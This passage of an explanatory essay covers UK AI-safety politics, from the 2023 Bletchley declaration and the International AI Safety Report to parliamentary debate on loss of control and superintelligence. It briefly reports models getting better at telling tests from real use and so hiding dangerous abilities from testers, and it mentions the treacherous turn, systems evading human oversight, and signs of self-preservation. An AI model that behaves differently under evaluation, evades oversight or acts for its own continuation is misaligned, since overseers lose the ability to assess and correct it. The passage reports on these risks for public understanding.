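On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and I. J. Good had broken German codes during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of risk. The White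 House had called such concerns speculative seven years earlier. The signatories did not commit to limiting what anyone could build, but the UK turned Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent institute for testing models, now called the AI Security Institute.

The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific review of the risks, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to Westminster Brief, the second involved about 100 experts and some 30 countries. The report summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments.

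Both editions define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In 2025 the experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause this. Some thought it was implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition again concluded that existing systems could not cause it, but said they were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. It also said that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Recognising a test is only part of Bostrom's treacherous turn, which also requires a hidden aim.

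Such language has spread among British officials and politicians. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A peer read out this passage in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). The House of Lords Library notes that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, has warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A former defence secretary, writing for RUSI, compared the threat from superintelligence to nuclear war and cited leading AI scientists and company heads in support.

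Not every politician is persuaded. On 3 February 2026, Lord Ranger said that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and asked what the government was doing now to help small AI companies win contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026).

Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2017 hearing, now wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he cited Bengio on models that show signs of self-preservation. He attributed the "control problem", which is the title of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to Stuart Russell.
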